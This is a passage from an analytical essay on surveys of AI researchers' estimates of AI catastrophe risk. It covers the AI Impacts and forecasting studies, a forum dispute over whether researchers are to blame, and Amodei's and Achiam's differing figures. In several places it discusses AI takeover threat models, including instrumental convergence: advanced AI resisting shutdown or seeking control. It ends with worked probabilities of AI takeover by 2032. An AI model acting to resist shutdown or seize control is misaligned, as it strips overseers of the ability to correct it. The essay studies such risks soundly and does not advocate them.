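The comparison is also too mild in two ways. The engineers' 10 percent is the chance of a crash if the plane takes off. The researchers' 10 percent allows for the possibility that nobody ever builds dangerously capable AI, so their estimate of the danger if somebody does may be higher. Passengers can also choose not to fly, whereas nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe.

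Sundin's own objection to the comparison was that there is no airplane. Nobody knew how to build a superintelligent AI, so asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. But the first jumbo jet flew 66 years after the Wright brothers did, and the respondents of 2022 collectively gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 37 years. A year later the figure was 24 years. An unfinished plane is also a good reason to ask about safety, because the designers can still change it or decide not to build it.

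A passenger deciding whether to board cares about the total risk, regardless of which engineer made the mistake. Field risk is therefore the right quantity for the question Harari and colleagues ask their readers, and for their conclusion that the whole industry should slow down. Lowering the figure from 10 percent to 5 would not persuade many people to board. The comparison becomes unfair when a reader concludes that a particular group of engineers knows its own plane is defective and is selling tickets anyway.

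### A larger survey with similar answers

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey with authors from six conferences and journals. It wrote to about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, or 15 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of both surveys. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025.

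| Outcome in the question | 2022: answers | 2022: median | 2023: answers | 2023: median | 2023: share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |
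| Extinction or similar from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The last row looks illogical because failing to control AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could lead to extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be chance, or that people find a specific, familiar story more likely than a general description.

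The gap in 2023 was smaller than the medians make it look. In one group, 47 percent of respondents gave an estimate of 10 percent or more, compared with 51 percent in the other. A median jumps from 5 to 10 when a few more people choose the higher of these two round numbers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* had already proposed this explanation for the first survey. Sundin accused Harari and others of picking the question with the more alarming answer. They did, but with another question they could still have written that "nearly half" of respondents gave 10 percent or more.

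Another result from 2023 is more directly relevant to recklessness. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Respondents therefore couldn't use the usual excuse that rivals would carry on regardless. Only 35 percent wanted slower progress, while 27 percent preferred the current speed and 39 percent wanted faster progress.

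Since 47 percent put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more, at least 12 percent of respondents (47 − 35) must have seen that much danger without wanting the field to slow down. They may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, as 68 percent of all respondents found good outcomes more likely than bad ones. They may also have doubted that a slower pace would make AI safer, and 70 percent of all respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. But someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and would not slow down even if everyone else did has more to explain than someone who only reports the 10 percent.

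### Who chose to answer

Several AI researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the danger of extinction for granted, and pointed out that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, so the people who respond are those keen to express their views.

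Grace replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* soon after the journal version appeared. The invitation had described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few recipients could have known that extinction would come up. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the subject. The median estimate was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about smarter-than-human machines, most of whom were presumably not campaigners.

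This is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the 5 percent figure, but it also makes the respondents less like the airplane's engineers. The questionnaire's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this", and an engineer who couldn't remember thinking about the airplane's safety would not have inspected the wing. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting.

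Even with these safeguards, "half of AI researchers" is an extrapolation. If 47 percent of the 15 percent who replied put the risk at 10 percent or more, the survey directly establishes that view for about 7 percent of the people invited. Grace argues, reasonably, that those who didn't reply probably don't differ enough to change the broad picture. She treats the numbers as rough guesses, useful mainly for disproving the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. She adds that governments have to guess anyway when they decide whether to speed up a technology or restrain it.

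AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its website still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026. The latest published figures in the series are therefore from October 2023.

### Percentages and odds

The strongest reason to distrust all such percentages comes from a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. AI experts in the tournament gave a median probability of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38 percent.

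The researchers also tested how wording affected estimates from members of the public. When people gave a percentage, their median estimate for extinction was 5 percent. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

A difference this large would change the airplane comparison. Few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing, but most accept a risk close to 1 in 15 million whenever they fly. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, about half as large.

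Grace answers that a researcher who meant 0.0001 percent, but felt she had to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why she would write 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if those answers were all confused attempts to express tiny risks. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, although more thought should have corrected a confusion about percentages. As far as Grace knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate.

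These are good replies, especially the last, since an example about lightning may pull answers down just as a scale from 0 to 100 pulls them up. But Grace cannot rule out some effect on experts. In a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that the tournament's participants had probably been affected too.

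AI researchers' answers to other questions do depend on wording. In 2023 they estimated an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they did not expect even odds of every occupation being automated until 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

More precise questions can remove some of the ambiguity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports AI experts' answers, from May and June 2026, about an AI-related disaster in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. The median expert put its probability by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 percent if progress is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are conditional estimates for the whole field, and the disaster is much milder than extinction. The 10 percent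 could sound identical to the figure in the airplane comparison if someone quoted it without that information.

### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers without asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024, it invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, picked at random from a larger list, to take part. It published the first results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

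O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted 3,718 answers by topic. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and job loss (7.1 percent). Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, and about another 4 percent named the problem of AI alignment or control.

Grace considers this survey's method weaker and puts its response rate at 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent because they counted everyone who started the survey, while Grace's figure matches the 4,260 responses they analysed. Both rates are lower than the 15 percent AI Impacts achieved in 2023.

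The larger difference is in what the two teams asked. The 3.4 percent is the share of researchers whose greatest worry is extinction, and many others may take the danger seriously. Karanam therefore goes too far in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". A researcher may put extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which she regards as certain. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more respondents had serious concerns about false information (86 percent) than about any other scenario listed, but the median estimate for extinction or something similar was at least 5 percent.

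O'Donovan and colleagues argue more convincingly that AI Impacts, by asking researchers for a probability, treats them as if they had special access to the future and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own results show that people's concerns depend heavily on whether they expect the technology at all. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not.

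They also asked about responsibility, which AI Impacts' extinction questions do not cover. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects. Under this principle, people are to blame for their own work, not for belonging to a field.

### High estimates from people who work on safety

The highest figures come from people who mostly work to reduce the danger. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave estimates from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent.

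The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and was mainly thinking of disasters such as nuclear war. The respondents' answers are also a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, because people who think the risk is high are more likely to make a career of reducing it.

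That selection makes the survey useful here, because it shows why a high estimate is not an admission of guilt. If it were, the people at this meeting would be among the guiltiest in the field, and a researcher who had never thought about the danger would be innocent. The figures do not measure how much any participant contributes to the risk, and working on safety does not prove that someone adds nothing to it. One participant wrote that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies, and thought this fine but not enough. If that is right, some efforts to reduce the risk may also help companies build more powerful systems.

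### Five Dreamliners a day

In January 2026, Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, also compared AI risk to air travel. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The expert estimates he cited put catastrophic risk from AI at between 2 and 12 percent by 2100. Noetel wrote that these estimates make AI at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day.

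The article's figure of 4,000 makes more sense as a comparison of deaths per year than of risk per flight. Five crashes a day with 300 people on each plane would kill about 550,000 people a year, or roughly 3,650 times the 150 annual airline deaths that Noetel mentions. Readers will probably assume the figure is based on the risk of death per flight, because the article gives that risk just before it. But dividing even the lowest estimate, 2 percent, by 1 in 30 million gives a factor of 600,000.

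On that reading, Noetel compared the whole AI field with the whole airline industry, which is at least a comparison of like with like. But the exact multiple depends heavily on which count of airline deaths is used. Learmount's *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance* gives 420 for 2025, and using that total instead of 150 would reduce the multiple from 4,000 to about 1,400. Noetel doesn't define "catastrophic" or show the calculation, so readers can't check how many deaths the estimates assume.

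The comparison to daily crashes also makes a possible future disaster look like a steady loss of life. Noetel calls this the level of risk that Australians "currently face", but the estimates cover the period to 2100, and the danger may be concentrated in a few years when AI becomes much more capable. The estimates also don't give a risk per chatbot conversation, AI model or company that could be compared with the risk per flight.

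Noetel used the comparison to argue for regulating the industry, and a risk estimate for the whole field is appropriate for that argument. The survey also shows how people who would bear the risk feel about it. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Half would refuse even a 1 percent risk in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. These respondents are in the position of the passengers in the question that Harari and colleagues asked, and their answers don't depend on which company would cause the catastrophe.

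## An online dispute over whether ordinary AI researchers are to blame

AI Impacts asked researchers about the danger from AI as a whole, but readers soon began arguing about what the answers implied about the researchers themselves. One argument began on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible, after *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) plotted every answer to the 2022 survey's question about long-run outcomes. On average, respondents gave a 50 percent chance to good outcomes, 31 percent to bad ones (including 14 percent to "extremely bad" ones) and the rest to neutral ones. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance had risen from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022.

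One commenter called the results "appalling". The commenter wrote that almost all machine learning researchers seemed to understand that "We might be the baddies", but carried on. A person of integrity, the commenter argued, would stop and reconsider if their peers thought their work "fairly likely to lead straight to an extinction-level catastrophe". The commenter suspected that curiosity, money and prestige had overcome the researchers' moral doubts, and called their behaviour "sociopathic".

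The survey doesn't support "almost all", since a quarter of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome no chance. The median answer was 5 percent, which most people wouldn't call "fairly likely". Another commenter pointed out that the typical respondent still expected AI to do more good than harm.

The critic also shifts from one group to another. The evidence about beliefs comes from people who had published at two academic conferences, but the critic then blamed "a few thousand" researchers connected with OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and a handful of other companies. These groups only partly overlap. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) counted 1,898 papers at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the two conferences. Of these, 61 percent had only academic authors, and about 16 percent had an author from Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind. AI Impacts took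 its sample from the following year's authors, so many respondents had probably never worked for any of the companies.

A later comment, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the AGI industry, avoids this mistake by applying the words "reckless and evil" only to people who work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). These people have at least chosen the goal that the critics think is dangerous.

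### Missiles and wind tunnels

Another commenter defended the researchers, writing that most of them don't believe their own research is dangerous or contributes to anything dangerous, and that "most of them actually are right about this". The commenter added that people in the field work on many things that aren't on the critical path to dangerous AI.

The critic answered that clever people are good at reassuring themselves. During the Cold War, an engineer who worked on rockets for nuclear missiles could tell himself that at least he wasn't working on guidance. A guidance specialist could say the same about the warhead, and someone who simulated the explosion could say that she never loaded the uranium. The defender thought it would be fairer to compare AI researchers with all aeronautical engineers and some physicists who study fluids. He would find it strange and unfair for an anti-nuclear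 protester to shout at an engineer who uses wind tunnel simulations to design cars, even though similar simulations can help design missiles.

The missile comparison works for people who share a project. Missile engineers follow a single design whose purpose they all know, and every part is necessary, so a guidance specialist deliberately helps to build a nuclear weapon, however narrow his task. An employee of a company trying to build superintelligence is in a similar position, even if she never trains a model. But a university researcher who proves a theorem about learning algorithms has no assigned part in anyone's design, and she lacks the purpose that the Model Penal Code requires of an accomplice.

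Her position is more like the car engineer's, but the wind tunnel comparison makes it look safer than it is. A better way of training neural networks often works on many kinds of network, whatever its inventor had in mind. Most of today's leading language models are based on the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in a 2017 paper on machine translation. General methods are a large part of the field. In Ashurst and colleagues' data, 27 percent of papers were mainly about algorithms and 17 percent about deep learning, while 15 percent were about particular applications. A researcher can't show her work is harmless just by pointing to the use she intends.

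The critic made this point more broadly, writing that "we have no idea which specific ML work" lies on the path to dangerous AI. If so, both sides have to rely on probabilities. The defender can't be sure that most research is harmless, and the critic can't be sure that a given researcher's work is dangerous, let alone that the researcher knows it is.

Suppose that a field of 20,000 researchers has a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that any catastrophe would draw on the work of 200 of them, whom nobody can identify in advance. Each researcher has a 1 in 100 chance of being among the 200. Her own-work risk is therefore

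10% × 1/100 = 0.1%

or 1 in 1,000. (These risks add up to far more than 10 percent because 200 people share each catastrophe.) The defender would turn out to be right about at least 19,800 researchers, whose work never contributed to a catastrophe. But none of them could have known this beforehand, and each would have run the same risk as the other 200.

The figure of 200 is invented, and the risk is unlikely to be spread so evenly. People who train the largest models have more reason to expect their work to matter than people who classify photographs of crops. Even a 1 in 1,000 risk might be worth avoiding when the harm is human extinction. But a researcher could reasonably ask how much of that risk would disappear if she stopped and someone else made the same discovery.

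### Knowing and not knowing

The critic said that researchers know they may be the baddies, but also that they tell themselves reassuring stories about their own work. These charges don't fit together well. A researcher who believes her story is at worst negligent. The charge of recklessness is more plausible against a researcher who suspects that her work might be dangerous and avoids thinking about it further, but a survey about the future of AI can't identify her.

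The critic also thought outsiders had no reason to trust researchers' judgments of their own work, but should perhaps listen to their worries about everyone else's. That makes sense if people are biased mainly in their own favour, but less sense if they also exaggerate the faults of others.

The forum post on four mindset disagreements raised a similar puzzle. It restated the survey result as a 10 percent chance of "our work" ending in catastrophe, and its author wondered why researchers who believed this showed so little alarm in public. He or she suggested that many were waiting for an unmistakable warning sign or thought of extinction as remote and abstract. Part of the puzzle comes from the phrase "our work", which makes an estimate for the whole field sound as if each respondent were admitting that their own work was dangerous. A researcher who thinks the field is dangerous but her own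 work is not has less reason to feel guilty, though she has just as much reason to worry about the outcome.

The forum user Violet Hour replied that many researchers may hold no such belief. In this view, they distrust abstract arguments without direct evidence and don't seriously consider literal extinction as an outcome. They will still give a number if asked in a survey, but it means "very little". Someone who made up a figure to answer a survey question might not consider it fair odds for a bet.

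Violet Hour offered this interpretation without data. It fits well with the wording effects that the Forecasting Research Institute found. But the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject gave figures no lower than the rest, and their answers are hard to dismiss as improvised.

If Violet Hour is right about many of the others, a survey answer is poor evidence that a researcher was aware of the danger before she filled in the form. The same answers would also be poor evidence for campaigners who cite them to show that experts are afraid. But a researcher who has answered the survey can no longer say that the question has never occurred to her.

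### How familiar researchers are with the arguments

A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), gives a better idea of what researchers knew. Most of the people invited had published at NeurIPS, and about a tenth of those invited responded. The 111 respondents had training or experience in machine learning. Two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. Field asked how well they knew certain ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

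One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, a system that designs batteries and one that trades shares would both fail at their tasks if someone switched them off, so each has a reason to prevent it. The idea is central to the argument that advanced AI might resist human control. Field wrote in the summary that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, about 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

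Most respondents to the same survey were aware that AI might be dangerous, even if many didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" or the argument behind it. Of them all, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. But 43 percent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI.

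Respondents who knew more about AI safety concepts tended to worry more. Field found that those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with differences in familiarity accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

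Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample may also explain part of the link between the two. They know safety terms from their jobs, they were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

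Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to establish that the texts had any effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that explaining the argument to researchers would be enough to worry them.

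This evidence makes the critic's charge of recklessness harder to prove against ordinary researchers. It somewhat supports a charge of negligence, at least against those who agree that people like them should be concerned about catastrophe and have never looked into why. But Field, like AI Impacts, didn't ask respondents about the danger from their own work.

### How scientists judge their own work

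The defender's claim that most AI researchers think their own work is safe is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. Surveys of AI researchers don't appear to have included a question comparing the danger of respondents' own research with that of their field. Studies of other scientists offer indirect evidence.

The largest of these studies, *Bounded research ethicality* (Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög, 2024), reports answers from 11,050 researchers in Sweden, a third of those invited. After reading eight rules of good research practice, the researchers rated how well they followed them compared with others in their field. About 44 percent said they did better than their colleagues, 55 percent said equally well, and fewer than 1 percent said worse. More of them also rated their own field above other fields (29 percent) than below (8 percent).

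Forty-four percent of people could be better than their colleagues, but it is hard to believe that almost nobody is worse, which supports the critic's suspicion of self-assessments. The second result suggests that researchers may also rate their whole field too generously, in which case their estimates of the risk from it could be too low. But both inferences are loose, because most of the rules concern matters such as honesty and record-keeping, and only one is about avoiding harm to people, animals or the environment.

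In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) asked more directly about danger. In early 2022 they surveyed life scientists at one American university who altered DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses, and kept 127 responses. Each participant answered questions about one kind of risk, such as laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of materials, or published results that others could use to cause harm. When asked how much harm their own laboratory could do if its staff were careless, 71 of 91 answered "no harm at all" or "a small amount".

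Many of them may have been right that their laboratories were harmless, since almost all worked at the lower levels of biological containment. They also said how often they thought about the risk and how often a typical scientist in their community should. Across the three kinds of risk, 67 of the 84 who answered both questions thought about it less often than they said others should. Among postdocs, students and staff asked about deliberate misuse, only 1 in 24 met the standard they had set. Their confidence therefore didn't rest on much regular thought about what could go wrong.

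Only 13 percent had received any formal training on deliberate misuse, and only 7 percent on the release of dangerous information. Yet large majorities said they were responsible, at least unofficially, for considering such risks.

Scientists seem to think about danger most when it is obvious. In Switzerland, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* found that awareness of possible misuse was greatest among people who handled harmful infectious agents and some who worked in synthetic biology. Participants thought awareness was low elsewhere. How obvious a danger is makes a poor guide in AI research, where general methods can have uses their inventors never intended, as both the critic and the defender recognised.

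The closest evidence on AI comes from NeurIPS, which in 2020 began requiring authors to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, including possible harm. Ashurst and colleagues examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers and found that 10 percent of authors had effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". The rate was 25 percent for theoretical work and 1 percent for work on the social aspects of machine learning. The conference allowed this for very theoretical papers, so opting out doesn't show that their authors were careless.

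Authors who did write something tended to emphasise the benefits. Statements contained an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". This is a crude measure, because a sentence that denies any negative effects also contains the word "negative", and authors who want to publish have little incentive to dwell on the dangers of their work. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports a close reading of a sample of 300 statements, which covered topics such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Neither study compares what authors thought of their own work with what they thought of the field.

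*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) warns that such a rule may suggest that individual technical researchers are the best judges of their own work, which the critic denied. NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist that still includes a question on whether authors have discussed possible harm. The average statement in 2020 was 169 words. The longest was 4,337 words, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was one of that paper's authors.

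## Dario Amodei's 25 percent and Joshua Achiam's one in a million

In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Joshua Achiam, who worked at Anthropic's rival OpenAI until 2026, had earlier put the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years at one in a million. Amodei's number is 250,000 times Achiam's, but the two estimates are compatible because they cover different outcomes and different periods.

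### What Amodei said

Amodei's estimates have stayed in much the same range since 2023. At a Fortune conference that July, he said he expected things to go really well but put the chance of their going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). By the autumn his range was 10 to 25 percent. CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe* takes that range from an interview, apparently The Logan Bartlett Show's October podcast *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023). It covered catastrophes on the scale of human civilisation, whether caused by AI systems going wrong or by people misusing them.

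At a 2025 summit in Washington, Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of the news site Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he replied "I really hate that term", then gave the 25 percent figure, along with a "75% chance that things go really, really well". Axios defines p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's own words are vaguer. In the remarks Axios quotes, he gave no deadline, listed no causes, and stated no assumption about how powerful AI would become.

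Amodei's two numbers add up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for a future in which AI is a mild disappointment or a mixed blessing. He may have been rounding, or he may have been thinking only of futures in which AI becomes extremely powerful, which would make the 25 percent a conditional estimate. If he gave those futures an 80 percent chance and saw no comparable danger in the others, his unconditional estimate would be 0.8 × 25 = 20 percent.

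Journalists have filled these gaps differently. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) took him to mean threats to whole societies, existential risks, badly misused AI and "runaway outcomes". The Washington Times (2026) included severe job disruption, which could ruin millions of lives without causing extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In September 2026 Axios listed the 25 percent beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for human extinction, as though both men had answered the same question. If 10 of Amodei's 25 percentage points stood for extinction or permanent loss of control and the other 15 for milder disasters, he would be at the bottom of Hinton's range, although his published number is above the top of it.

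### Whether the 25 percent describes Anthropic

Amodei was talking about AI in general, so his figure is a field risk. He didn't say how much of it he expected to come through Anthropic. Dividing the figure by the number of leading companies to estimate Anthropic's share can be too generous to him if the companies are in a race that only one of them will win.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, describes the situation as such a race. In 2025 he wrote that even the chief executives taking part have said that "whoever wins has a significant probability of causing human extinction". The passage appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it soon.

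Amodei mentioned neither extinction nor a winner at the summit, so his remark alone doesn't support Russell's wording, but the arithmetic of a race does support Russell's point. Suppose that exactly one of four companies will build superintelligence, that each is equally likely to do so, and that the 25 percent consists of 15 points for the winner losing control of its system and 10 points for misuse by other people. Before anyone has won, each company has a 15/4 = 3.75 percent chance of winning and then losing control of its system. If it wins, that chance rises to 15 percent. The 3.75 percent is lower only because each company will probably lose the race, so it offers little comfort to a chief executive who is trying to win.

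### Punishing people for candour

Some critics have drawn conclusions about Amodei directly from his 25 percent estimate. One used to argue, roughly, that Amodei gives about a 25 percent chance to something close to human extinction, that he is working to build superintelligence, and that this is not good. The critic was quoting from memory and had changed "really, really badly" to near-extinction. In a later online note, the same critic said it had been a mistake to be so hard on Anthropic.

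The note ranks three positions. The best is to have true beliefs and act consistently with them, the second best is to have true beliefs and act inconsistently with them, and the worst is to have false beliefs. Someone who starts with false beliefs may have to pass through the second position to reach the best one. Critics who attack people in the second position for inconsistency create pressure to return to false beliefs, because an executive who sincerely thinks AI is safe isn't open to that criticism.

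An executive under that pressure might find it easier to keep the belief and stop giving numbers. Axios reports that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has said he is optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". "Pretty high" could mean 2 percent or 40 percent, so critics can't multiply it by eight billion people and confront him with the result.

The critic withdrew only part of the accusation. In the note, the critic still treats Amodei's actions as inconsistent with his beliefs and urges people who make AI more capable to work on safety or leave the field. For those who won't, the critic recommends Anthropic first and Google DeepMind second, on the grounds that both have safety teams and a better safety culture than OpenAI. This ranking is a judgment about marginal effect, since it assumes that these people will do the work somewhere and is based on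 where they would do the least damage.

It is a good argument for being careful with the number, but it doesn't excuse anything Amodei does as head of Anthropic. Knowing about a risk makes a charge of recklessness more serious, so his critics are entitled to cite what he believes. They could check their own motives by imagining a second executive who runs an identical company but puts the risk at zero. If they have no complaint about that executive, they are objecting to Amodei's admission rather than to his work.

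The ranking also takes for granted that Amodei's belief is true. Achiam, at least in 2022, would have disputed that.

### What Achiam's estimate covered

Achiam gave his estimate in about 2022, in an online thread criticising the effective altruism movement. In September 2024 he became head of OpenAI's new mission alignment team, whose job was to promote the company's stated aim of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit everyone. When OpenAI disbanded the team, he became the company's "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he had left by August 2026.

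Achiam's promotion drew attention to his old posts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is far more worried than Achiam, at first read the low estimate in one of them as a denial that misaligned AGI posed any real risk, much as critics had read Amodei's high estimate as a confession. A week later Mowshowitz apologised and published *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a long collection of Achiam's statements.

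Achiam called the probability of "everyone dead in 10 years" "extremely small (1e-6)", meaning one in a million, and the probability of everyone being dead in 100 years "much less than 100%". The second estimate is compatible with 1 percent and arguably with 50. He also thought AGI might contribute to extinction unintentionally, for example if people used a helpful system's discoveries to build a superweapon. In later posts he called existential risk "real, even if unlikely" and wrote that "we should definitely reduce" it.

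Achiam thought that anyone who put the chance that AGI would "immediately and intentionally kill everyone" at 5 to 10 percent or more was "absolutely not thinking clearly". This criticism may not apply to Amodei. His 25 percent has no deadline, and his earlier range explicitly included misuse by people, so an AI system that kills everyone at once and on purpose might account for very little of the 25 percent.

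Mowshowitz objected that nobody could be sure enough of his own understanding of AI to justify one in a million. Ord and colleagues found the same problem in the safety case for particle colliders. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Achiam's picture of AI is badly wrong, and a 1 percent chance of extinction within the decade if it is. The possibility of error then contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times his whole estimate. Mowshowitz found the number less crazy once he saw that it covered only extinction by 2032, and not a case where everybody was still alive then but extinction had become inevitable.

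### Four ways to reach one in a million

A commenter asked Achiam what lay behind the figure. Did he think that AGI, meaning AI good enough to replace top human experts at most non-physical work, would not exist by 2032? Did he think that such AI might exist, but not the much smarter systems that could take over? Did he expect misaligned AI to cause trouble without ever taking control? Or did he think a takeover was plausible, but not one that killed everyone?

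The answers matter because each would lead to a different opinion about how dangerous AI is. If everyone can die by 2032 only through an AI takeover, then

P(everyone dead) = P(advanced AI) × P(takeover | advanced AI) × P(everyone dead | takeover)

where "advanced AI" means a system capable enough for a takeover to be a serious question. The invented numbers below all multiply to one in a million.

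| Main reason for the low figure | Advanced AI by 2032 | Takeover, if it arrives | Everyone dead by 2032, if takeover | Overall chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives too late | 0.001% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 200,000 |
| AI doesn't take over | 20% | 0.005% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Takeover leaves survivors | 20% | 10% | 0.005% | 1 in 50 |
| Some of each | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |

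Someone in the first row thinks that an advanced AI system would be as likely as not to take over, and her estimate of extinction is low only because she doesn't expect such a system in the period the estimate covers. If rapid progress persuaded her that the chance of its arriving was 20 percent, her estimate would rise from one in a million to 2 percent. Someone in the second row already puts that chance at 20 percent, so she would have no reason to change her estimate.

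The third row is the most misleading. A permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe even if people survive it, so this person's probability of catastrophe could be as high as 2 percent, or 20,000 times the number she gave. The commenter, whose own view was closest to this row, thought a successful takeover would probably leave some people alive but might well kill billions and would end human control of the future. The commenter therefore asked Achiam for the probability of a violent takeover given AGI by 2032 instead.

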